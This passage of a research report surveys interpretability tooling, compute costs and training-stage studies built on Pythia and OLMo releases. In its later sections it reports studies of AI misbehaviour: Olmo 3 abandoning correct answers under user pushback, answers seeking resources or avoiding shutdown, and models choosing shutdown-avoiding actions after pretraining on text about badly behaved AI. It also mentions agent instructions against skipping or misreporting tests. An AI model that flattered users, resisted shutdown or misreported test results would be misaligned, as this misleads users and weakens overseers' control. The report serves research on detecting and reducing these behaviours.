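Here h is the activation, d is the latent's direction and α is the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the feature and a negative α pushes it away. In Google DeepMind's example, the model normally answers a question about its favourite activity by saying that it has no personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" features turned up, it replies that it likes plundering for treasure. The program above makes the same kind of edit but returns only the scores for the next token, so a researcher would apply the hook at every step to get a whole reply.

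Adding αd to the real activation also keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Changing a latent's strength and passing on x̂ instead would lose that part, and that loss alone might change the model's answer. A researcher can check whether the latent matters by repeating the test with a random direction of the same length.

The open library *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs from released transcoders. It calculates the direct effect of each active latent on later latents and on the answer. The user can then change a latent and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. The graph also has error nodes, which represent the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder did not reconstruct. If much of the influence on an answer comes from error nodes, the graph explains little about how the model produced it.

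### Dictionaries for Llama and Qwen

Llama Scope, released in 2024, covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (May 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a larger collection, with residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Two of these are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) presents SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models.

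| Release | Models | Places in the model | Text used for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP, transcoders | SlimPajama (public) |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, mostly base | Residual stream, attention, MLP, some transcoders | Private |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, base and chat | As above, plus transcoders for every layer and tools that span layers | Private, with public prompts for chat |
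| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, six of them base | Residual stream | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs (2026) | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, chat | Residual stream, attention, MLP | FineWeb-Edu (public) |

Gemma Scope 2 is the only one of these with tools that span layers, and Qwen-Scope has no transcoders, so Gemma 3 is the natural choice for tracing circuits. The private training text is a smaller drawback for a dictionary than for a language model because outsiders can test a released dictionary on any text they like, even though they can't retrain exactly the same one.

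*Qwen-Scope* describes using a dictionary to investigate why a Qwen3 model answered an English question partly in Chinese. The team ranked the latents by their strength on the bad answer and found a strongly active one for Chinese text (number 6159). Steering against it removed the Chinese. The paper also describes finding a latent for a given behaviour by comparing average strengths on examples that show the behaviour and examples that don't. This can be quicker than searching through explanations, and it works for dictionaries without them.

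Users of Qwen-Scope need to be careful with the first token of a text, because the Qwen team left extremely large activations out of training, and these occur most often there. Delisle and Tan found that the error outside the main direction was typically about 99 times the overall FVU when they included such activations, and almost equal to it when they did not. Gemma Scope's training also left out the special token that opens each text, so it is best to ignore any latents that fire on it.

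## How much setup time and compute did these resources save?

A released model or feature dictionary saves its users a training run, and the developers' records show roughly how much compute that run took. TransformerLens and nnsight mostly save researchers' time, which is much harder to measure. Neither makes a model run faster on a researcher's own machine.

### Loading and patching on a local machine

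Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, who built nnsight, timed four libraries on one machine with four H100 GPUs. Each library loaded a model and then patched one batch of 32 Mary and John sentences.

| Library | Load GPT2-XL (1.5B) | Load Llama 3.1 8B | Patch GPT2-XL | Patch Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| baukit | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 0.07 s | 0.35 s |
| pyvene | 3.1 s | 5.7 s | 0.07 s | 0.35 s |
| nnsight | 3.5 s | 6.0 s | 0.07 s | 0.34 s |
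| TransformerLens | 9.0 s | 20.6 s | 0.21 s | 0.33 s |

Baukit does little more than make it convenient to attach PyTorch hooks, so its times are a reasonable estimate of what hand-written code would achieve. None of the other libraries was clearly faster. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the rest to load a model, probably because it first converted the weights to its standard form. It was also much slower at patching GPT2-XL, but not the larger models.

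An extra 15 seconds hardly matters to someone who loads a model a few times a day, and the delay may not apply to TransformerLens 3.0, which keeps the original weights. But for a researcher with suitable processors, none of these libraries runs faster than plain hooks, so the saving has to come from writing and checking less code.

### When it pays to run a model remotely

NDIF's models are already in memory, so its users skip the loading step. Using OPT models of eight sizes, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that remote execution saved time from about 3 billion parameters upwards. The whole gain came from the skipped loading. The patch itself took longer on NDIF at every size they tested, so a researcher who has the hardware and runs enough patches eventually does better locally. If setup takes S seconds and each run takes r, the two totals are equal after this many runs:

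n = (S_local − S_remote) / (r_remote − r_local)

| Model | Local setup | Local patch | Remote setup | Remote patch | Runs until the totals match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 1.9 s | 0.12 s | 0.4 s | 0.49 s | about 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.33 s | 0.5 s | 1.00 s | about 8 |
| OPT 66B | 23.7 s | 1.89 s | 0.4 s | 2.74 s | about 27 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 1.99 s | 0.7 s | 2.37 s | about 114 |

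The remote times varied by a tenth of a second or more, so the last column is approximate. At these speeds, patching all 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B takes about 6 minutes locally and 17 minutes on NDIF. nnsight can bundle many runs into one request, which should remove some of the delay. When Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues described NDIF, it handled requests for a model one at a time, so other users' requests could add a wait.

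For most groups, getting the processors at all is a bigger problem than a few seconds of loading. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B are too big for one machine with eight 80-gigabyte processors. Renting two such machines for an eight-hour day at $2 per processor-hour costs $256, including the time the processors are idle while the researcher looks at plots. Eligible NDIF users avoid this bill, although public money still pays for the hardware.

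European researchers have less access to such a service. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European cluster compatible with NDIF and notes that general-purpose supercomputers such as LUMI and MareNostrum 5 are not set up for interactive work on a model's internals. Research groups may have plenty of compute nearby and still spend days getting a large model to run on it.

### Jobs that generate a lot of text

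The time it takes to patch one short batch is a poor guide to how long it takes to record activations while a model writes thousands of answers. In these longer experiments, the speed of the underlying software matters far more than loading time. Companies that serve models to many users rely on programs such as vLLM, which combine requests efficiently, and in 2026 interpretability developers began building on these programs.

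In a test by its developers, *vLLM-Lens*, an add-on published in the UK government's code repository, generated 1,000 answers with OPT 30B and saved the residual stream at one layer. It was 8.1 times as fast as Hugging Face Transformers, 10.6 times as fast as nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. At that last ratio, a ten-minute vLLM-Lens job would take about seven and a half hours with TransformerLens.

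These figures are somewhat biased towards vLLM-Lens, because its developers ran the test on the cluster they had tuned it for. They also found that a forthcoming version of nnsight was just as fast on one processor. vLLM-Lens works only with the residual stream, so the head-by-head experiment on Mary and John would need extra code. But it can handle very large models such as Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Testing three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from that model took under four and a half minutes on 16 H100s.

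*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents a similar tool, which runs the Neuronpedia website. Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face Transformers on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but a demonstration of one method on the same model was only about 7 times as fast. The saving evidently depends a lot on the job, and the figures for both tools come from their own developers. Still, even a sevenfold gain would cut an overnight run to a couple of hours.

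### What it would cost to train Pythia again

A common rule of thumb says that training a transformer takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to adjust it. For Pythia 6.9B, trained on 300 billion tokens, this gives

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3.0 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations

An A100, the type of processor EleutherAI used, can perform at most 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Large training runs might reach 40% of that speed. At that rate, the run would take about 28,000 processor-hours. Biderman and colleagues report 33,500, so they reached about 33% of the maximum speed. On their 128 processors, the run would have taken about 11 days.

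| Training run | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 510 (A100) | $1,000 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 33,500 (A100) | $67,000 |
| All eight Pythia sizes, once | 136,070 (A100) | $272,000 |
| All the training for the Pythia paper | 544,280 (A100) | $1.1 million |
| Olmo 3 32B reasoning model | about 1.4 million (H100) | $2.75 million |

The Pythia total is four times what one set of eight models required, because EleutherAI trained on two versions of the Pile and trained everything twice. It repeated the training because three of the sizes had used a larger batch than the others, and the two largest models had finished with a different learning rate. Anyone training a suite privately could easily make a similar mistake and might not have the money to start again. Even EleutherAI used only one random seed, because Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25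 would cost about $10 million.

Multiplying $67,000 by the number of studies that used Pythia 6.9B would greatly exaggerate the saving, because hardly any of those groups would have trained such a model themselves. Without Pythia, they would have used another model or dropped the question. For the 70M model, the training cost is closer to a real saving, since many university groups could afford $1,000 of computing time. But a model they trained themselves would not match Pythia's seven other sizes.

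Checkpoints also make new training cheaper. Biderman and colleagues retrained only the last 7% or 21% of a run to test the effect of changing pronouns in the training data. For the 6.9B model, retraining the last 7% takes about 2,300 processor-hours, or $4,700, which a research grant might cover.

Using the checkpoints still takes storage and compute. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of Pythia 6.9B takes up 14 gigabytes, and all 154 checkpoints take up about 2.1 terabytes. A test that takes five minutes on the finished model takes nearly 13 hours across the full set, not counting downloads. It usually makes sense to test about ten checkpoints first, then more from the interval where the result changes.

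### One dictionary or a whole suite

Training a single SAE on a small model should cost no more than a few dollars. An SAE with M latents for activations of d numbers has about 2dM parameters, so the rule of six gives 12dM operations per token. For one layer of GPT-2 small (d = 768), training an SAE with 24,576 latents on 300 million tokens takes about 7 × 10¹⁶ operations, and running GPT-2 to produce the activations takes about the same again. Together, these take roughly 20 minutes on an A100 at 40% of its top speed. Small jobs rarely run that efficiently, but the estimate of a few dollars allows for a slower run.

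The same calculation gives a much larger number for a modern model. Training a dictionary of 131,072 latents for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B on 8 billion tokens, as in Gemma Scope, takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations for the SAE and about 7 × 10¹⁹ to run the first half of the model. The total would take around 265 A100-hours, or $530. Lieberum and colleagues report 45 milliseconds per training step for an SAE of this size on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At 4,096 activations per step, training on 8 billion tokens would take about 24 hours, not counting the time to produce the activations.

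Storage is the other difficulty. Activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes of disk, and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (22 petabytes) in total. They found that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. Stored activations also let them retrain an SAE with a different sparsity setting without running Gemma again. Keeping the processors busy required more than a gibibyte of data per second for each SAE, so the team built servers that fed the same data to several training jobs. Google DeepMind reported storing about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, nearly five times as much as Lieberum and colleagues stored.

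A researcher who needs only one SAE and already knows the right settings can train it on activations as the model produces them, without storing them. But the first choice of sparsity is often wrong, and each new attempt then requires running the model again.

Whether a shared suite saves computing overall depends on how many of its dictionaries people would otherwise have trained. GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations by the rule of six. Gemma Scope used just over a fifth of that, so about 6.3 × 10²², five times as much as Pythia 6.9B. That gives a rough break-even point:

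- If each study needs one large dictionary like the layer 20 example, the suite repays its computing after about 530 studies.
- If each study needs a large dictionary for all 126 places in Gemma 2 9B, one study would cost about 13,000 A100-hours, or $26,000. The suite repays its computing after about 11 studies.

The suite is therefore easiest to justify by work that follows a computation through the whole model. If computing is the only saving, it would take 530 single-layer studies to break even, which is a lot. If training a dictionary properly also takes a researcher a week, at $300 a day, the cost per study rises from $530 to about $2,000, and the break-even point falls to around 140 studies. But some users would otherwise have made do with a smaller dictionary or a different method, so the suite saves them less than either cost suggests.

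Training one's own dictionary is often the better choice for small models, for models without a released suite, or when the behaviour being studied is rare in ordinary web text. A shared dictionary also lets another group look up exactly the same latent and check claims about it.

For the largest open models, producing activations may be the hardest step. *Interpretability infra at frontier scale*, from the interpretability research company Goodfire, warns that a simple setup might process about 100 tokens per second. At that speed, 3 billion tokens would take 347 days, compared with less than two days at 20,000 tokens per second. Goodfire reached tens of thousands of tokens per second by modifying SGLang, a fast program for serving models, but this required more engineering than most university groups can take on for one project.

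### Testimony and adoption

The evidence on working time is much weaker. In 2025, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali wrote on Manifund that more than 500 public code repositories depended on TransformerLens, including projects from Meta's researchers and from the safety organisations Redwood Research, METR and Apollo Research. Ali was urging people to donate to the library, but the count is easy to check. It shows that many people found TransformerLens worth using, but it doesn't measure the hours they saved. Some of the repositories may be coursework or abandoned projects, and the count leaves out private code.

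Callum McDougall said on the same page that the library had been "invaluable" in creating the ARENA course. McDougall knows how well beginners manage with the library, but also maintains a course that depends on it. Nanda, whose own projects stood to benefit from the grant, wrote that open research software speeds up the work of people outside large organisations. All three know the library well and wanted it to get more money.

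Their enthusiasm is plausible partly because the library has to save each user very little time to justify its cost. Meyer requested $13,000 for the new loader. At $300 per working day, users would recover that amount by saving 43 days in total, or about 40 minutes for each of the 500 repositories. If the finished version cost ten times as much, they would need to save about seven hours per repository, which is still modest for a project that would otherwise have to write and debug its own hooks.

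We can't determine the actual saving from this argument. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues measured computing time rather than researchers' time, and their comparison of code length covers only a few short examples. Larson announced a user survey for TransformerLens in April 2026, which could at least collect estimates from people who don't maintain the library. But users may overestimate what a library saves them, since they rarely run the same experiment both with and without it.

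A randomised trial could measure the saving directly. Each participant would set up two similar patching experiments on unfamiliar models, one with a library and one with plain PyTorch hooks, in random order. The clock would stop only when the scores matched a reference answer, so that a fast but wrong result earned no credit. If the difference in log time between the two attempts had a standard deviation of 0.6, the number of people needed for the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect would be about

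N = (2.8 × 0.6 / ln(time without ÷ time with))²

A trial would need about six people to detect a halving of the time, and about 57 to detect a 20% cut. The 0.6 is a guess, but a trial of this size would not be expensive. Giving half the participants a coding agent would also be worthwhile, because few researchers now write all their hooks by hand.

### Coding agents in 2026

Coding agents can now write much of the code that these libraries were meant to save researchers from writing. The developers of vLLM-Lens found that agents could add new hooks to it fairly easily but struggled to reason about vLLM's internals. This suggests that agents help most when someone has already built a small, well-organised codebase for them to extend.

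They have also made the libraries easier to maintain. Each new architecture in TransformerLens 3.0 needs an adapter. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, writing one includes specifying details such as the model's type of normalisation and how it encodes word positions. When version 3.0 came out, Larson was working on a tool that would have Claude, Anthropic's model, draft these adapters. The project's instructions for agents, TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, now include a single command that takes an agent through the whole process.

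This made it possible to add at least 26 new adapters in one pull request, which appears in the GitCode copy of the repository. Its commit messages credit Claude Fable 5 as co-author. Version 3.0 had launched with 48 architectures after more than a year of work, although much of that time went into designing the system that the new adapters use. Many of the new adapters reproduced the original model's logits exactly. For several large models, the agent could test only a tiny version with random weights, and the full models still needed checking on bigger hardware.

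The work also uncovered errors in code that people were already using. Dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some values to zero, could stay on when a researcher ran a finished model. The same sentence could then give different activations each time, and a patching score would be partly noise. The library's general code also rotated position information the wrong way for Baidu's ERNIE models, which made the logits wrong by as much as 13.6. An error that large could reverse a logit difference of 3 without causing a crash.

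The maintainers worry enough about such problems that their instructions forbid agents to skip a failing test, report tests they have not run, or dismiss a difference as rounding error without evidence. Reviewers also rerun the tests. Lin compared interp-engine, which was itself built with AI assistance, with other tools on more than 50 models and found mistakes in several of them.

Coding agents probably reduce the time that a library's ready-made code saves, because they also make it faster to write the same code without the library. As an invented example, suppose a researcher needs eight hours to write code with plain hooks and four to check it, but only two hours and one with a library. The library saves nine hours. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour with plain hooks and half an hour with the library, and checking takes as long as before, the library saves three and a half hours,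 three of them in checking. Checking seems likely to make up a larger share of the saving in practice too. A library that hundreds of people have tested is more valuable when new code is quick to write and nobody has read it closely.

Agents don't reduce the 33,500 processor-hours it took to train Pythia 6.9B or the memory that Llama 405B needs, and they could well increase the demand for compute and memory. A researcher who used to set up one experiment a week and can now set up ten will spend far more of the budget on running them. This increases the value of released checkpoints, ready-made dictionaries, hosted models and software that runs large jobs quickly. Maintainers have been improving support for large jobs too. The change log in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* shows that version 3 has since gained support for splitting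 a model across several processors, which it lacked at launch.

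## Which research on training and data needed released checkpoints and corpora?

Many papers cite Pythia or OLMo, but a citation doesn't show that the work depended on the release. To judge whether it did, it helps to ask whether the researchers could have got the same result from a model's final weights alone and, if not, whether they could have trained a suitable model themselves, and at what cost. Wang and colleagues needed only final weights to find the name mover heads in GPT-2. But someone studying how a particular model acquired an unwanted behavior can't substitute a newly trained model, because its training history would be different.

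### Pythia's three case studies

The Pythia paper includes three studies that, according to Biderman and colleagues, no earlier suite would have allowed. In one, on gender bias, the team resumed training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end (the last 7% of the run), using the same text with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They did this for four model sizes between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and for the 1.4B model they also tried changing the last 21%. The original models were trained on the unaltered text in the same order, so they served as controls that differed only in the pronouns.

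On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches occupations with stereotypical pronouns, bias fell at every model size. The 6.9B model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Bias also fell on CrowS-Pairs, but the scores were so noisy during training that the team could not tell whether the model or the test was unstable. Neither test was designed for models that only continue text.

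This experiment needed more than final weights, because fine-tuning a finished model on altered text shows the effect of extra training, not what the model would have become on a different corpus. The released checkpoint also saves a group the roughly $67,000 that the original 6.9B run would cost. Even so, few have taken up the method. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a call for more research on training itself, that work on gender bias has yet to build on it.

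Another case study asked whether a model memorises more of what it reads late in training. The team gave the model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. If the order of the text made no difference, memorised sequences would turn up at a constant rate, and the number n in each batch would follow a Poisson distribution:

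P(n) = λⁿ e^(−λ) / n!

Here λ is the average number per batch. The counts for the 12B model fit this formula very well, so the team concluded that order has little effect.

In their position paper, Biderman and colleagues report that later studies with better methods overturned that conclusion and confirmed the original suspicion that models memorise more of the data they see late in training. The Poisson check may not have been sensitive enough to detect this. If the average batch contained five memorised sequences, but the rate climbed steadily by 50%, from four at the start of training to six at the end, the standard deviation of the counts would be 2.31, compared with 2.24 at a constant rate. That difference is hard to see in a plot of the whole distribution.

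This study needed the corpus and its exact order, but the finished model was enough for the memorisation test. The remaining case study also needed intermediate checkpoints. Biderman and colleagues gave the models trivia questions and simple arithmetic, and counted how often the relevant names or numbers had appeared in the text each checkpoint had been trained on. After about 65,000 steps, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions with frequent terms. Smaller models showed little sign of this, and those under a billion parameters did badly on the tasks throughout. In multiplication, the performance gap between the most and least frequent tenths of the numbers widened as training went on.

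Frequency may not be the whole cause, since a number like 10 is both common and easy to multiply by. But the finding about timing was new. Earlier studies had found the link in models such as GPT-J and BLOOM, which had public training data but too few checkpoints to show when it arose. Reproducing the result without Pythia would require training its three largest sizes, which account for most of the $272,000 cost of the eight models.

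### Forecasting what a large model will memorise

Before paying for a large training run, a developer may want to know whether the model will be able to recite private records known to be in the corpus. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested two ways to forecast this for Pythia 12B that need less compute than the full run. They looked at what smaller Pythia models had memorised and at early checkpoints of the 12B model itself.

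Precision is the share of sequences forecast to be memorised that the fully trained 12B model did memorise. Recall is the share of the sequences it memorised that the forecast included. The compute column below is a rough estimate based on model size and the amount of training text.

| Forecast based on | Share of the 12B model's training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
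| Finished 1.4B model | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B model after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| Finished 6.9B model | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B model after 85 million sequences | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B model after 126 million sequences | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

High precision is of little use to a developer who mainly wants to be sure that a private record won't be memorised. If the 12B model memorises 1,000 private records, predictions from the 1.4B model would identify only about 554 of them. Recall rose above 0.9 only after most of the training budget had been spent.

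An early draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. In the corrected version, partly trained large models have an advantage only at very small budgets. The smallest model trained with a given amount of compute is the best predictor from about a tenth of the full budget upwards. The 2026 position paper still cites this study as showing that checkpoints forecast memorisation better than smaller finished models, which the corrected numbers don't support in general.

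Pythia was almost the only suite the forecasting study could have used. The GPT-Neo models were trained on slightly different data from one another, and Cerebras-GPT came without intermediate checkpoints. Without a second suitable suite, Biderman and colleagues could not check whether their results held for models trained on other data. Three years later, predicting memorisation in pretraining is still an open problem. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, from November 2026, reports success on the easier problem of predicting what a model will memorise in fine-tuning before the fine-tuning starts.

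### When the Mary and John circuit forms

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used Pythia's checkpoints to find out when name movers appear. They studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, looking for the circuits behind the Mary and John task and three other simple tasks. Patching every connection at every checkpoint would have taken too long, so they used gradients to estimate how much each connection mattered. They then kept the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

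Name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, or roughly steps 950 to 3,800, at about the same time as the ability to do the task. Larger models did not develop either much sooner. However, all the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, which may partly explain the similar timing.

The heads that performed the task later changed. In the 160M model, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step of the circuit contributed at successive checkpoints and found that the overall method stayed the same as other heads took over. This matters for monitoring a model through one of its heads, because further training could shift that head's role to another without any visible change in behaviour. The tasks were very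 simple, though, and a more complicated ability might have several possible circuits.

Studying how these heads form would have been fairly cheap without Pythia, because they form in the first 3% of training. Training all six sizes on 8 billion tokens takes about 2.8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is around 620 A100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or $1,250, and perhaps twice as much in practice because small models run less efficiently. The team saw heads change roles by following the same models through all 300 billion tokens, which would cost about $47,000.

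At least one example supports Nanda's guess that some parts of a finished model are leftovers from earlier training, though it doesn't come from Pythia. The position paper describes neurons that respond to only one of a network's possible outputs. These neurons turned out to be remnants of early training that made the finished network perform worse, although they had seemed a promising way to understand it.

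### How Olmo 3 learned to give in to users

Olmo 3's released training stages let researchers trace sycophancy, which matters more directly for alignment. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7B Instruct model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then followed each with one of 11 objections of varying force. The model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning left the rate about the same.

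Reading the preference pairs turned up only 11, out of about 260,000, in which a user corrected a fact, and none of those rewarded the model for abandoning a correct answer. Removing up to 60,000 pairs that an automatic method had flagged as suspicious barely helped.

The problem lay in which models had written the answers. For nearly half the pairs, Ai2 had used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write the preferred answer and a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write the rejected answer. The large model gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. If C writes all the preferred answers and R all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the preferences is

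reward(y) = ln(p_C(y) / p_R(y))

where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two writers give to an answer y. Training therefore pushes the model towards whatever makes C different from R. That includes better writing, which Ai2 wanted, and a greater readiness to agree, which no single pair reveals.

Blank and colleagues tested this by rerunning preference optimisation from the released supervised checkpoint. When they trained on only the Qwen pairs, the model gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they reversed the labels on the same pairs. They also trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. Training a model to imitate the preferred answers, without showing it the rejected ones, produced less than half the increase.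 This is strong causal evidence, much better than the team could have got by comparing finished models from different companies.

To find out why Olmo 3 gives in about a third of the time, the team needed the supervised checkpoint, the preference data and the record of which model wrote each answer. The final weights would have shown only how often it gives in, and OlmoTrace would not have led them to the cause because it looks for matching words. They didn't need the pretraining corpus. The same kind of preference data more than doubled sycophancy in Tülu 3, for which Ai2 has published all of the post-training. Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, and Meta released the weights of that model but not its pretraining corpus.

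### Other changes between stages

Testing only the finished model can also miss large changes during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) presents 76 tasks designed to reveal instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as resources or continued operation because they help with almost any goal. In the study, Olmo 3's answers showed this tendency on 19 tasks after supervised fine-tuning, 29 after preference optimisation and 35 at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but the final model's answers showed it on only nine. With 76 tasks, the smaller changes during reinforcement learning could be due to chance, but the drop from 35 to nine is too large for that.

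Other weaknesses hardly change. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), Olmo 3's score for spotting made-up statistics started at 0.02 and reached only 0.06. Its score for telling coherent descriptions of a source's methods from incoherent ones dipped from 0.44 to 0.39 after preference optimisation, then rose to 0.61 with reinforcement learning. A developer who saw that improvement might wrongly assume that the model had become better at judging evidence in general.

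*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked odd habits that Tülu 3 had picked up from its supervised data. Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning strengthened some of these habits and weakened others, but generally did not remove them. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting which habits would strengthen and which would weaken.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that an OLMo base model refused few of the harmful requests it was tested on, while every later version refused nearly all of them. Any open-weight family with a base model and a chat model would allow the same before-and-after comparison, but OLMo's checkpoints from separate training stages also show that supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce the change.

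Pretraining can still affect how a model responds to these later stages. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared versions of a small model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining and then went through identical supervised and preference training. Any consistent differences at the end must come from pretraining. Public code makes such controlled reruns much easier. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which studied how to tell whether OLMo 2 had been trained on a given text, reran Ai2's reinforcement learning with the original commands and changed only practical settings such as names and file locations.

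Reruns can also show how much data it takes to change a behaviour. *Answering in the User's Variety* reports an attempt to make OLMo 2 1B reply in the user's dialect by adding preference pairs to Ai2's mix. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the total, had no detectable effect on dialect features outside the added pairs. Adding 60,000 worked, but the model then also used dialect with people who had written in Standard English.

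### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Some questions require training a new model, no matter how much others have released. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether removing text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data produces a model that is hard to misuse. They could not use Pythia's weights to answer this, because those models had already been trained on whatever the Pile contains on the subject. Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model tend to only suppress it, and a modest amount of further training can bring it back.

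The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with unfiltered text and some with filtered text. A keyword search flagged documents for removal, and in some versions a small classifier then selected which of these to keep. The strictest version removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. Even the most compute-intensive filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

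Accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing, on questions about the removed subject that did not list possible answers in the prompt. The strictest filter lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, only from 44.9% to 43.2%. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences could. They could still use dangerous information in the prompt, though, and no defence in the study withstood such prompts combined with further training.

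O'Brien and colleagues used the architecture of Pythia's 6.9B model, its tokenizer and EleutherAI's training software, but trained from scratch on DCLM, a newer public corpus. Using Pythia saved them some design work and let them copy a well-understood model, but another open architecture would have worked nearly as well. The public corpus was more important, because filtering training data requires access to the text. Each run took about 15,600 H100-hours, or $31,000 at $2 an hour, and the contract for all the pretraining runs came to $476,000.

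### What happens when a model reads about misaligned AI?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) built directly on these models in *Alignment Pretraining*, which tested whether training a model on a lot of text about AI systems behaving badly makes it more likely to behave badly itself. They compared four 6.9B models. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. For the other two, they added invented documents, about 1% of the training data, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems chose badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

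The test gave each model a situation and two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. The invented documents covered the situations in one group of questions. A second group used situations the documents did not cover, to test whether the effect would spread.

| Pretraining text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
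| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones and worked better than removing the subject from the training data. Part of the difference remained after all four models had the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples made the bad choice 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the real world, and the budget allowed only one training run per model. The model trained on bad examples also behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text, and nobody has fully explained why.

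Tice and colleagues reused the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as their baseline, which saved them one run of about 20,000 H100-hours, or $40,000. For post-training they used Olmo 3's supervised data and followed its preference method. They wrote that the paper "would not have materialised" without the open work of groups including EleutherAI and Ai2, which spared them from building training software or collecting a corpus. The preference method may have affected their results, because it relies on the kind of contrast between writers that Blank and colleagues later linked to sycophancy, and some of the test questions are about sycophancy. All four models had the same post-training, so the comparison is still fair, but the scores might all have been lower with a different method.

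Follow-up work could be far cheaper. Adding good examples only in a final billion tokens of training gave a rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when they were present throughout. Scaling down from the full run, training on a billion tokens takes about 36 H100-hours, or $73, plus the cost of writing the documents and post-training the model. Any group with a released base model could try adding examples at this late stage.

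### Which studies could have gone ahead anyway?

The costs below are rough, and they cover only the training that a release made unnecessary.

| Study | What it used from the release | Without the release |
|---|---|---|
| Why Olmo 3 gives in to users | Stage checkpoints, preference pairs and their writers | Impossible for Olmo 3, though other models could reveal the general effect |
| Instrumental answers and judgement of sources, by stage | Stage checkpoints | Impossible for Olmo 3 |
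| Memorisation forecasts; term frequency | Several sizes, checkpoints, corpus and order | Possible but costly: up to $272,000 |
| Changing pronouns late in training | A late checkpoint, corpus and order | Possible but costly: $67,000 for the largest model |
| Circuit formation | Checkpoints of six sizes | About $1,250 for the early part, $47,000 for the whole run |
| Pretraining on text about AI | A baseline model and post-training data | Possible but costly: $40,000 for another run, plus new data |
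| Filtering out dangerous knowledge | Pythia's architecture and software | Pythia was merely convenient, but a public corpus was essential |
| Refusal before and after post-training | Base and later versions | OLMo was merely convenient |

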